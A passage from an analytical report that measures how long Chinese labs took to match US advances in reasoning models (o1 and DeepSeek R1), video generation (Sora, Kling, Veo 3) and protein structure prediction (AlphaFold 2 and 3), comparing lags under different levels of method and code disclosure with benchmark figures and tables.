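Hiding the raw reasoning made distillation harder but did not prevent it. In November 2024, a team led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that it had collected tens of thousands of long solutions from o1 through OpenAI's paid interface and fine-tuned an existing model on them. The fine-tuned model beat o1-preview on AIME. The team presented this partly as a warning that a lab could take this shortcut and present the result as its own research. DeepSeek could have done the same.

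Scientific American reported that when the referees for *Nature* asked, DeepSeek said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did concede a less direct influence through the web pages its base model had learned from. According to the *Nature* supplement, some of these pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said it had not added any such text on purpose.

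Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI examples, but he thought other labs' replications had shown that the recipe worked well enough without them. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders cannot check directly whether it included such examples.

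R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not copy o1's reasoning. Any copied examples would most likely have been among the few thousand used in R1's first training stage or the 800,000 used in its third. R1-Zero used neither set and still scored within two points of R1 on AIME. After training on the first-stage examples alone, R1 scored 59.0%, well below the 77.9% that R1-Zero reached without them. The web pages in the base model's training data cannot have contained much of o1's reasoning either, because OpenAI had published only a few samples of it.

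DeepSeek also ran a control experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before anyone outside OpenAI could have collected o1's outputs. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 22.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. On the 2025 exam it solved 18.1%, compared with 4.6%. This confirms that the method works without o1's outputs, but it doesn't show that the method alone explains all of R1's performance, since R1 solved about 80% of the 2024 problems.

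The evidence makes it unlikely that R1's mathematical ability depended on copied reasoning. OpenAI's outputs may have helped with R1's general knowledge and style, but DeepSeek's control experiments did not test this.

Another of DeepSeek's experiments suggests that OpenAI was right to hide o1's raw reasoning. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size reached 72.6% after being fine-tuned on 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared with R1. For a model of that size, learning from a stronger model's written reasoning worked better than reinforcement learning. If OpenAI had shown o1's full chains of thought, a rival could probably have produced a good imitation sooner and at lower cost. Hiding them may therefore have gained OpenAI more time than hiding the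 algorithm did.

### What happened after DeepSeek published R1

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek described its method in detail, released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, and showed R1's full reasoning. R1 was therefore open by the definitions used here. This makes it a useful comparison with o1, which appeared four months earlier and depends on the same basic idea.

Small replications appeared within days. On 24 January 2025, four days after the release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reported applying R1-Zero's method to a three-billion-parameter model. The model learned to play a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and it began to check its own attempts. The experiment cost less than $30. Scientific American quotes Sun as saying that almost all work on reinforcement learning in language models in 2025 "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another".

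These replications confirmed that the method worked, but they did not match R1, because a number game is much easier than AIME, as DeepSeek's own failures with small models show. The first comparable result from another Chinese lab was Alibaba's QwQ-32B, released on 5 March 2025, 44 days after R1. Alibaba reported 79.5% on AIME 2024, almost the same as R1's score. DeepSeek had taken 130 days to pass the AIME score that OpenAI announced for o1. On this test, Chinese labs took about three months less to match the published method than the one OpenAI had only sketched.

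The index doesn't clearly confirm the difference. In the September 2026 edition, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released on 28 April 2025, scored 0.1 points below R1. If a score within one point counts as a match, the lag is 98 days, a month less than DeepSeek took to match o1-preview by the same rule. If a match requires a higher score, the first is Moonshot's Kimi K2 on 12 July, after 173 days, six weeks more than DeepSeek took. In the edition from around the end of 2025, Qwen3-235B scored slightly above R1 and would have counted as a match under either rule.

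Even the faster match on AIME cannot be credited entirely to DeepSeek's paper. Alibaba had released its first reasoning model in November 2024, so it was improving an existing system when the paper came out. Alibaba could also download R1 and collect as much of R1's reasoning as it wanted, which OpenAI had made impossible with o1.

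## Sora: a sparse report and a product that rivals released first

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI demonstrated Sora, a model that generates video from a written description, and outlined its design the same day. It did not open Sora to the public until 9 December. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, had begun letting people use a comparable model, Kling, six months earlier. With o1, suspicions of distillation made it hard to tell how much a rival had worked out for itself. This is hardly a problem with Sora, because Chinese labs had little of its output to train on beyond the clips OpenAI published.

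### How Sora generates a video

Sora is a *diffusion model*, which means that it learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes each example with random noise, and the network tries to recover the original. In the usual form of the method, the mixture is

noisy version = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

where a runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (nothing but noise). At a = 0.25, the network sees half the original signal plus 0.87 times the noise. To make something new, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's description as a guide.

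OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) gives the steps in outline:

1. A compression network turns the video into a much smaller set of numbers, called a *latent* representation. It compresses in time as well as in height and width.
2. The system cuts the compressed video into *spacetime patches*, each covering a small area for a short time. The patches play the role that tokens play in a language model.
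3. A Transformer receives noisy patches and the text description, and predicts the clean patches. This combination is a *diffusion transformer*.
4. A decoder converts the finished patches back into pixels.

OpenAI trained Sora on both images and videos by treating a still image as a one-frame video. It kept the videos in their original aspect ratios, because a version trained on square crops sometimes generated videos with the subject only partly in view. It also trained a separate model to write detailed captions for every training video, and used GPT to expand users' short prompts into similarly long descriptions.

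OpenAI said its report left out "model and implementation details". The report did not disclose how many parameters Sora had, how strongly the first network compressed video, how large the patches were, where the training videos came from or how much compute training took. But it showed that the design could produce a minute of high-definition video and that samples improved markedly with more training compute. This encouraged rivals, as o1's graphs later did.

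### How much was already public

Sora's central idea had been public for 14 months when the report came out. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced the U-Net, the network most image generators then used, with a Transformer working on latent patches. Peebles later joined OpenAI and was one of the Sora report's two lead authors.

Their system compressed an image of 256 × 256 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32. Dividing that grid into 2 × 2 patches gave 256 tokens, while 4 × 4 patches gave 64. Smaller patches therefore require more computation, as do deeper or wider networks. Peebles and Xie found that models with more computation per image consistently had a lower, and so better, FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones. Their largest model reached an FID of 2.27 on a standard collection of photographs, the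 best result at the time. They released their code and weights, so this part of Sora's method was open by the definitions used here.

Most of the other parts were public too. The captioning technique came from OpenAI's own paper on the image generator DALL·E 3, and Google researchers had published a way to train on images of mixed shapes. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, a newsletter article on the announcement, pointed out that diffusion models for video, Transformers for video and diffusion transformers for images already existed. At least one recent paper had combined all three. OpenAI's main contribution was to show that the combination worked well at large scale. The report itself only sketched Sora's method, but a specialist could fill in many of the details from the papers it cited.

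### Vidu and Kling

ShengShu Technology, a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University, presented its model Vidu in Beijing on 27 April 2024, 72 days after Sora. Vidu generated clips of up to 16 seconds at 1080p. Its developers did not need the Berkeley design, because members of the team had published their own diffusion transformer, U-ViT, in September 2022, three months before Peebles and Xie. Jun Zhu, ShengShu's chief scientist, still described a demonstration effect. He said that Sora had turned out to follow the same technical route as his team and had made them more determined to pursue it.

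At first the public could only watch Vidu's clips. On 6 June Kuaishou announced Kling and let people on a waiting list try it through a video-editing app, though they needed a Chinese telephone number to join. Kuaishou advertised videos of up to two minutes at 1080p and 30 frames a second, but early users got clips of about five seconds. Kling opened to users worldwide on 24 July, and Vidu did so on 30 July with clips of four or eight seconds. OpenAI eventually released a faster version of Sora, called Sora Turbo, to paying ChatGPT subscribers in the United States and many other countries. Its videos were limited to 20 seconds, which was shorter than OpenAI had advertised.

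Kling's first trial came 3.7 months after Sora's demonstration date, which is Kuaishou's response time. Counted from Sora's access date, the lag is *minus* 6.1 months. Kuaishou therefore reached users first, but this does not show that it made the advance before OpenAI, which had a working system by February at the latest. Kuaishou is unlikely to have responded so quickly by distilling Sora, because Sora was not yet open to the public. OpenAI had given some safety testers and artists early access, but that is an unlikely source of enough training data.

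US start-ups moved at the same pace without OpenAI's recipe. Luma released Dream Machine on 12 June 2024, and Runway announced Gen-3 Alpha on 17 June. Chinese companies show no sign of an extra delay at this stage, unlike with GPT-4 and the full o1. Running one of China's largest video platforms also gave Kuaishou an advantage that few language-model developers had.

### From selected clips to measured quality

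A polished clip is weak evidence that a lab has matched Sora, because developers choose which clips to show and viewers can't know how many failures came before a good one. OpenAI stated on its launch page that Sora had generated all the videos there "without modification". That rules out editing, but OpenAI could still have chosen the best clips.

*Movie Gen*, Meta's paper on its own video model, published on 4 October 2024, provides a better comparison. Assessors chose the better of two videos, and Meta reported a net win rate, the percentage of comparisons Movie Gen won minus the percentage it lost. The rate was about 35 points against Runway's Gen-3 and 61 against Luma, but only eight against Sora and four against Kling 1.5, which Kuaishou had released on 19 September. The margin of error was about five points. Kling 1.5 thus did at least as well against Movie Gen as Sora did, even though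 Meta had to use Sora clips that OpenAI had picked for publication. The comparison is indirect, because the assessors did not compare Kling with Sora and the prompts differed.

Once Sora was open, researchers could also run it on VBench, an automatic test that academics in Singapore and Shanghai introduced in 2023. VBench has 16 measures. Seven concern quality, such as whether a person's appearance stays the same from frame to frame and whether motion is smooth. The other nine concern agreement with the prompt, such as the right number and colour of objects. The total gives quality four times the weight:

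total = (4 × quality + agreement with prompt) / 5

Alibaba published these scores in its 2025 report on Wan 2.1, its own video model.

| Model | Quality | Agreement with prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kling, 2024 version | 83.4 | 75.7 | 81.8 |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 85.1 | 75.8 | 83.2 |
| Sora | 85.5 | 79.4 | 84.3 |
| Wan 2.1, largest version | 86.7 | 84.4 | 86.2 |

Wan 2.1 beat Sora mainly by following prompts better. According to Alibaba, an earlier, closed version had already scored 84.7 on VBench, an automatic test, in January 2025, so the first match dates from that month. But a difference of less than half a point is weak evidence of which videos people would prefer, and developers can tune models to score well on VBench, as they can on other public benchmarks.

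| Matching threshold | First Chinese match | From Sora's demonstration | From public access to Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows 16-second clips at 1080p | Vidu, April 2024 | 2.4 months | −7.4 months |
| Some members of the public can use it | Kling, June 2024 | 3.7 months | −6.1 months |
| Users worldwide can sign up | Kling, July 2024 | 5.3 months | −4.5 months |
| Does as well against Movie Gen as Sora's selected clips | Kling 1.5, September 2024 | 7.1 months | −2.7 months |
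| Higher VBench total | Wan 2.1, January 2025 | 11 months | 1 month |

The 11-month figure has the same flaw as some of the o1 figures, because it runs from the February demonstration to a match with a later version. The seven-month figure is the most informative, because it compares quality with what OpenAI had shown in February. Seven months is also the usual gap between the two countries.

### Movie Gen: a long paper that came too late to copy

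Meta disclosed far more about Movie Gen than OpenAI had about Sora. Its 92-page paper described the architecture, training stages, data filters and results of experiments with alternatives. The largest video model had 30 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 100 million videos and a billion images, using up to 6,144 NVIDIA H100 chips. Meta did not release the weights.

With such a paper, a reader can calculate what OpenAI had left out. Movie Gen's main model produced 256 frames of 768 × 768 pixels, or 16 seconds at 16 frames a second. The compression network shrank each of the three dimensions eightfold, to 32 × 96 × 96, and each patch covered 2 × 2 points of one compressed frame. The number of tokens was therefore

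32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728

A full minute at the same settings would take about 276,000 tokens and 14 times as many attention comparisons. This helps explain why companies that advertised one- or two-minute videos sold much shorter clips.

Tencent released HunyuanVideo, with 13 billion parameters, on 3 December 2024, 60 days after Meta's paper. Alibaba released the weights of Wan 2.1, whose largest version had 14 billion parameters, on 25 February 2025, 144 days after the paper. Both companies also published code and a technical report, so they disclosed more than Meta had. If their models were copies of Movie Gen, these lags would be very short for a published method.

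Both reports cite Meta's Movie Gen paper, but the designs suggest shared earlier research more than copying. All three models are diffusion transformers trained with flow matching, a method closely related to ordinary diffusion that researchers had published in 2022. The Chinese models differ from Meta's in the parts where its paper would have been the obvious guide. They compress time fourfold instead of eightfold. Meta combined three separate networks to read the prompt, while Tencent relied mainly on a large language model that also handles images, and Alibaba used a single multilingual text encoder. Tencent could hardly have designed, trained and tested a model of this size in the 60 days after Meta's paper, so most of the work must have come earlier. Alibaba had more time to adopt details such as Meta's data filters, but its design can be explained without assuming that it did.

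It is also unclear whether either company was catching up with Movie Gen. In Tencent's own test, 60 assessors compared videos for 1,533 prompts and preferred HunyuanVideo to three other Chinese models and to models from Runway and Luma, but Tencent didn't include Movie Gen or Sora. By Meta's figures, Kling 1.5 was already within the margin of error of Movie Gen before Meta published anything. Movie Gen is therefore a poor control for Sora, because publishing a method can't speed up a match that rivals have already achieved.

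### Veo 3 and synchronised sound

Until 2025 most generated video was silent, and users added sound afterwards. Movie Gen used a second model to add music and sound effects to a finished clip, but it couldn't produce speech. Google's Veo 3, announced on 20 May 2025, generated dialogue, sound effects and pictures together, so people's lips moved with their words. US subscribers to Google's most expensive plan could use it the same day.

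Google disclosed little about the method. Its short technical report described separate networks that compress the sound and the video, and a Transformer that then removes noise from both at once. It gave no sizes, settings or details of the data. Generating sound and video together seems to matter. In *VABench* (2026), an academic test of video with sound, models that do this did significantly better on human speech than silent video models paired with separate audio models.

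For this capability there are blind preference rankings. On the website Arena, people see two videos made from the same prompt and vote without knowing which model made which. The site turns the votes into *Elo* scores, a system that comes from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Equal scores mean winning about half the votes, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64%. Only scores from the same ranking are comparable.

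Baidu advertised Chinese speech for its MuseSteamer model in the summer of 2025, but Alibaba's Wan 2.5, previewed on 24 September, was the first Chinese model with synchronised sound to place well on Arena. It did not match Veo 3 in quality. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, a copy of the ranking from February 2026, lists Wan 2.5 at 1267 and Veo 3 at 1340, so voters would prefer Veo 3 about 60% of the time. In LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2025) ranking of 12 December 2025, the best Chinese entry was seventh, behind four from Google and two from OpenAI.

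Wan 2.6 followed a few days later and closed the gap. On 6 March, Arena (2026) gave Alibaba's best model, which CodeSOTA (2026) identifies as Wan 2.6, 1347 points with an uncertainty of 17, compared with 1341 for Veo 3 and 1351 for its faster variant. The first clear Chinese lead came with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, this model also generates sound and picture together and can produce several shots in one pass. On 12 May, Arena had ByteDance at 1457 and the best Google entry at 1372, which corresponds to ByteDance winning 62% of the votes between them.

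| Matching threshold | First Chinese match | From Veo 3, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Places higher in a blind ranking of silent video | Seedance 1.0, June 2025 | Under 1 month |
| Generates sound and picture together and is ranked on Arena | Wan 2.5 preview, September 2025 | 4 months |
| Level with Veo 3 on Arena | Wan 2.6, December 2025 | 7 months |
| Clearly ahead of all Google models on Arena | Seedance 2.0, February 2026 | 9 months |

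The first row comes from ByteDance, which reported in June 2025 that Seedance 1.0 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's silent-video rankings, ahead of Veo 3. When Veo 3 came out, Chinese companies were therefore behind only in generating sound with the video, which was new and which Google had barely explained. They took about seven months to match it.

Google's secrecy may have contributed to those seven months, but OpenAI did not have Google's method either. OpenAI released its next model, Sora 2, with synchronised dialogue and sound effects on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Sora 2 and Veo 3 both score 1340 in OpenEnvision Lab's copy of the ranking. OpenAI took 4.4 months to match Veo 3 and Alibaba took about 6.9, so two and a half months of the delay were specific to the Chinese side. That difference was similar for GPT-4 and the full o1. As in those cases, secrecy may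 account for some of the 4.4 months that both companies needed.

### The rankings in late 2026

The lead has changed hands several times since. In a June 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*, Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 were tied at 1,211, well ahead of Google's Veo 3.1 at 1,094 and Sora 2 at 1,080. But Google had released a successor, Gemini Omni Flash, in May. According to Agentpedia, it led Arena's ranking on 10 June with 1,527 points to Seedance 2.0's 1,466, although it had received only about 2,600 votes.

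Alibaba's Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video ranking in the top three in early September, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), IT之家's weekly summary of Arena results. By mid-November newer models had pushed it to eighth, and IT之家 listed two versions of Seedance in sixth and seventh. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, released on 5 November, took first place in both of Arena's video rankings, according to DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*.

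Chinese models rank higher on a different task, making videos from a still image. For Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, evaluators compare such videos with sound. In late October 2026 the top seven models were too close to separate with confidence, and five of them were Chinese. MiniMax H3 was nominally first with 1140 points, and Google's entry was fourth with 1132. A month later MAGI-2, a 480-billion-parameter model from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, took first place in Artificial Analysis' image-to-video ranking, as 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reported. Sand.ai plans to release the weights.

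MiniMax H3 also ranked first on the Chinese test SuperCLUE in October, with 71.5 points to 67.4 for Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash. But 快科技's *中国AI视频模型比拼* (2026) notes that a model received zero for any prompt it refused or could not complete because of limits on length or content. These zeros lowered the scores of Google's model and Seedance 2.5, so part of the difference reflects company policy rather than video quality. Across these rankings, the US no longer has a stable lead from which to measure a lag.

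The length of a clip has improved much less than its quality. Google's newest model generates 15 seconds at a time (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* reports that Kling 4.0, which went into testing in September 2026, reaches 30 seconds. MAGI-2 also reaches 30 seconds, half the length OpenAI demonstrated in February 2024. None of these models would meet a threshold of a one-minute clip from a single generation, but neither did the product OpenAI sold.

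OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, attributes the decision to the amount of compute Sora used, and OpenAI cut other server-intensive side projects at about the same time. In October, The Information reported in *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* that the company planned to bring it back.

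## AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3: one line of research under changing disclosure

Protein structure prediction allows a cleaner comparison between levels of disclosure than video did. DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, outlined its AlphaFold 2 system in November 2020 and published the method with code and weights in July 2021. In May 2024 it described AlphaFold 3 but withheld the code for six months. Baidu wrote its own code and reported a comparable system less than four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. Chinese companies had taken up to a year to retrain the open AlphaFold 2, but they had less reason to hurry because anyone could download the original.

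### Predicting a protein's shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can find the shape with methods such as X-ray crystallography, but this is slow. A prediction program starts from the amino acid sequence alone.

AlphaFold 2 first looks up related proteins from other species and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to change together as the proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change on one side of a contact often requires a matching change on the other. The network combines many of these clues to estimate the amino acids' relative positions, then calculates coordinates. AlphaFold 3 also predicts the structures of complexes, in which proteins bind to DNA, RNA, drug molecules or other proteins.

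Researchers test these programs on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. The main contest, CASP, takes place every two years, and a second one, CAMEO, runs continuously. A common measure of accuracy is the TM-score, which compares the predicted and true positions of each amino acid after laying one structure over the other:

TM-score = (1 / L) · Σ 1 / (1 + (dᵢ / d₀)²), where d₀ = 1.24 · ∛(L − 15) − 1.8

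L is the number of amino acids and dᵢ is the error for amino acid i in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). For a protein of 150 amino acids, d₀ is about 4.6, so an amino acid 4.6 ångströms out of place counts half. A perfect prediction scores 1.

### RoseTTAFold and the sketched period

DeepMind won CASP14 by a wide margin and presented AlphaFold 2 at the contest's conference, which opened on 30 November 2020. It published no full method at the time. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five ideas from the presentation:

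1. The network reads the aligned sequences themselves, where older programs used statistics computed from them.
2. It uses attention, which handles links between distant parts of the chain better than the earlier technique, convolution.
3. Two tracks, one for the sequences and one for distances between amino acids, repeatedly exchange information.
4. A further network refines the atoms' coordinates directly, and rotating the protein does not change its result.
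5. Training adjusts all the parts together, from the final coordinates back to the input sequence.

Baek's team at the University of Washington tried many ways of combining these ideas. A two-track network did considerably better than the team's earlier program, which had been the second-best method at CASP14. Adding a third track for three-dimensional coordinates improved the results again. The team entered this system, RoseTTAFold, in CAMEO on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after DeepMind's presentation. Over the next five weeks, RoseTTAFold beat every other server in the test on 69 medium and hard proteins, though AlphaFold 2 was not taking part.

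On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold was still less accurate than AlphaFold 2. Its average error was 2.6 ångströms where it predicted that its structures would be reliable. DeepMind later reported a median error of about one ångström for AlphaFold 2 across the contest, leaving out the worst 5% of each protein, and 2.8 for the next best method. The RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2 figures cover different proteins and use different averages, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. Even so, RoseTTAFold's predictions let crystallographers solve four structures that they had previously tried and failed to solve.

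Baek and colleagues could not tell whether missing knowledge or missing hardware caused the remaining gap. They had to train on pieces of 260 amino acids because memory was limited. DeepMind had reported using several GPUs for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one GPU after the database search.

DeepMind published the AlphaFold 2 paper, code and weights on 15 July 2021, after seven and a half months in which only a sketch of the method was public. *Science* published the RoseTTAFold paper the same day. No Chinese lab had matched AlphaFold 2 by then, so this period shows only that the Chinese lag was at least seven and a half months.

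### Uni-Fold and HelixFold

DeepMind's open release of AlphaFold 2 included code to run the model but not to train it, so a lab that wanted to train its own version had to write the training code from the paper's description.

DP Technology, a Beijing start-up, did this first. It released Uni-Fold in December 2021, five months after DeepMind's paper, according to BestHub's *How Uni‑Fold + Alibaba PAI Boost Protein Structure Prediction*. DP Technology's project page, *Uni-Fold-JAX*, describes it as a modified copy of DeepMind's code with training added. A rewritten version, released in August 2022, trained in about four days instead of 11 and was at least as accurate as the original in its developers' tests.

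Baidu's version came out in July 2022, 12 months after DeepMind's paper. In *HelixFold*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2022) trained the model from scratch and compared it with AlphaFold 2 on 371 CAMEO proteins released after DeepMind's paper. HelixFold's TM-score was 0.889, against 0.886 for AlphaFold 2. On GDT-HA, a stricter measure, HelixFold scored 0.744, against 0.755 for AlphaFold 2. The evidence for this match is much firmer than for most matches in language models, because Baidu could run both models on the same proteins.

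The training run took 7.5 days on 128 NVIDIA A100 chips, or about 23,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $46,000, compared with $1.7 million for Meta's copy of GPT-3. Compute, the main alternative explanation for the GPT-4 lag, was therefore a minor obstacle for a company of Baidu's size.

Chinese scientists could download and use AlphaFold 2 on the day of release. The lags of five and 12 months instead measure how long companies took to produce a version that they could retrain and modify. Wang and colleagues were mainly trying to make training faster and reduce its memory use.

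### AlphaFold 3: a detailed paper without code

*Nature* published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, by Abramson, Adler and colleagues, online on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 3 kept the general plan of AlphaFold 2, in which one large network works out how the parts of a structure relate and another produces the coordinates. It simplified the first network and replaced the second with a diffusion model, which removes noise from atom positions as Sora does from video.

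The AlphaFold 3 paper's supplement gave the algorithms in *pseudocode*, a step-by-step description that a person can follow but a computer cannot run. OpenAI gave labs trying to match o1 far less information. DeepMind withheld the code and weights, and instead offered a website for non-commercial use.

Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues objected in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, which more than 1,000 scientists signed, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. They complained that the website allowed only ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules, although predicting how these bind was one of the paper's central claims. They also predicted that turning the pseudocode into a working program of similar accuracy would take "months of effort". Roland Dunbrack, who co-wrote the letter, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked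 for the code without getting it.

*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal considers factors such as biosecurity and accepts that some code cannot be openly available. In those cases it works with authors on alternatives such as pseudocode. According to a *Nature* report excerpted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, DeepMind said the AlphaFold 3 website balanced researchers' access against the company's commercial interests. DeepMind's spin-off Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs.

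DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November 2024, and Goddard (2024) told colleagues the same day in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. The code was for non-commercial use only, and scientists had to apply for the weights.

### HelixFold3 and Protenix

Baidu published its report on HelixFold3 on 30 August 2024, 114 days after the AlphaFold 3 paper and more than two months before DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code. Baidu reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's for proteins, nucleic acids and conventional small molecules, and released HelixFold3's code for academic research.

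Baidu probably did not rely on distillation, because the paper was a far better source. At ten predictions a day, one account on DeepMind's website would have provided about 1,100 structures in those 114 days, though a team could have opened more accounts.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had also released an early version of its Protenix model by the time DeepMind released the code. Its technical report, *Protenix*, followed in January 2025, eight months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. ByteDance reported state-of-the-art accuracy on several tests, including PoseBusters, in which a program must place a small molecule within two ångströms of its true position in a protein. AlphaFold 3 had correctly placed about 76% of the molecules in the original version of that test.

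US followers were no faster than Chinese ones. The San Francisco start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024 and reported 77% on PoseBusters. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 in November, after four months of work, according to MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1*. Chinese labs therefore had no extra delay in this case, unlike with GPT-4 and the full o1.

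All these claims of equality come from the developers, and others have been a little more reserved. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, from October 2025, Wankowicz says that the teams reproducing AlphaFold 3 "have gotten close, but not super precise". A near match on common types of molecules therefore took three and a half months, and an exact match may have taken longer.

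The start date is also open to question. DeepMind had shown early results from the new AlphaFold on its website on 31 October 2023, without explaining the method. HelixFold3 took ten months if counted from that date. For the first six months, rivals knew what the system could do but had no paper to work from.

### Licences as a reason to rebuild

Even after November 2024, DeepMind's terms ruled out commercial use of AlphaFold 3, so companies could not use it to develop drugs. One way round this was to rebuild the model. *Introducing Boltz-1*, from MIT's Jameel Clinic, presents Boltz-1 as the first model with AlphaFold 3's accuracy to be fully open for commercial use. The team also released its training code, weights and data.

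The restrictions affected academic work too. *CONFIDE* (2025), a study of errors in structure prediction, used Boltz-1, citing "copyright restrictions on alphafold3". By withholding AlphaFold 3's code and limiting its use, DeepMind gave other developers a reason to build substitutes quickly, which they had not had with AlphaFold 2. *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* (Callaway, 2024) reported that several teams were already planning open versions within a month of the AlphaFold 3 paper.

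### IsoDDE: the method withheld as well

Isomorphic Labs disclosed much less about its next system. On 10 February 2026 it announced IsoDDE, a drug-design engine that predicts structures and how strongly a drug will bind. Its 27-page report gives results but few details of the method, and outsiders cannot use the system. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’*, Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open versions of AlphaFold, calls IsoDDE a major advance and adds that "we know nothing of the details".

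The closest claim to a match came 4.7 months after IsoDDE, on 4 July 2026. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) presents OpenDDE, a model from Aureka, which is based in California and Shanghai, and says it predicts complexes about as accurately as IsoDDE. The evidence is mostly about antibodies and the molecules they bind. On 164 newly released complexes, OpenDDE got 66.4% of the binding surfaces at least roughly right, compared with 50.0% for a later version of Protenix, 25.0% for Boltz-1 and 16.7% for Chai-1.

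Those are large gains over other open models, but in Aureka's own comparison OpenDDE still trails IsoDDE's reported results. OpenDDE also does not yet predict binding strength, one of IsoDDE's main abilities. It is therefore at most a partial match, and the company behind it is only partly Chinese.

### Withholding code and withholding the method

| Public at the start | Start | Follower and threshold | Lag |
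|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch of AlphaFold 2 | November 2020 | No Chinese match before DeepMind published | Over 7.5 months |
| AlphaFold 2 paper, code and weights | July 2021 | Uni-Fold, December 2021: working training code | 5 months |
| AlphaFold 2 paper, code and weights | July 2021 | HelixFold, July 2022: about equal accuracy after training from scratch | 12 months |
| AlphaFold 3 results only | October 2023 | HelixFold3, August 2024: comparable on common molecules | 10 months |
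| AlphaFold 3 paper and pseudocode | May 2024 | HelixFold3, August 2024: comparable on common molecules | 3.7 months |
| AlphaFold 3 paper and pseudocode | May 2024 | Protenix report, January 2025: state-of-the-art on several tests | 8 months |
| IsoDDE results only | February 2026 | OpenDDE, July 2026: partial match | Over 4.7 months |

Disclosure is a poor explanation for why the table shows Baidu catching up three times as fast when DeepMind withheld the code. In 2024 Baidu could reuse what it had built for HelixFold, and much of AlphaFold 2's open code still applied to AlphaFold 3. The field had also grown, and rebuilding AlphaFold 3 was the only way to get an unrestricted version.

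The 3.7 months are more useful as an upper limit, because they include the time Baidu spent reading the paper, writing the software, preparing data, training the model and testing it. Baidu would have had to do most of that work even with DeepMind's code, since the code released in November again covered only running the model. Withholding it therefore delayed Baidu's near match by less than four months, and probably by much less. Cottier's estimates of how much time OpenAI's training code would have saved GPT-3's followers were similarly small.

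Withholding the method seems to have delayed rivals more. A strong academic team with only a sketch of AlphaFold 2 was still behind after seven months, and nobody in China matched AlphaFold 3 in the six months between the first results and the paper. But these periods also came earlier, when rivals had had less time to work, and limited hardware held back the academic team.

Code and method are also hard to separate. Sherman, another scientist quoted by Science News, attributes the last small differences from AlphaFold 3 to settings and tweaks that its developers know but that appear in neither the code nor the supplement. A lab can publish a detailed paper and its code and still withhold some of this knowledge.

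## Models announced but not released: olympiad mathematics and Claude Mythos Preview

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores in olympiad mathematics but did not release the models that achieved them. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. Rivals had neither the method nor general access to the outputs, so ordinary distillation could do little to help them. They mainly gained the knowledge that such results were possible. DeepSeek matched the olympiad scores after 4.3 months. By late October 2026, six and a half months after Anthropic's announcement, no Chinese model had matched Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

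### Gold-medal scores at the 2025 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for high-school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems. Markers give each written proof up to seven points, and a correct answer without a valid argument earns little. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points.

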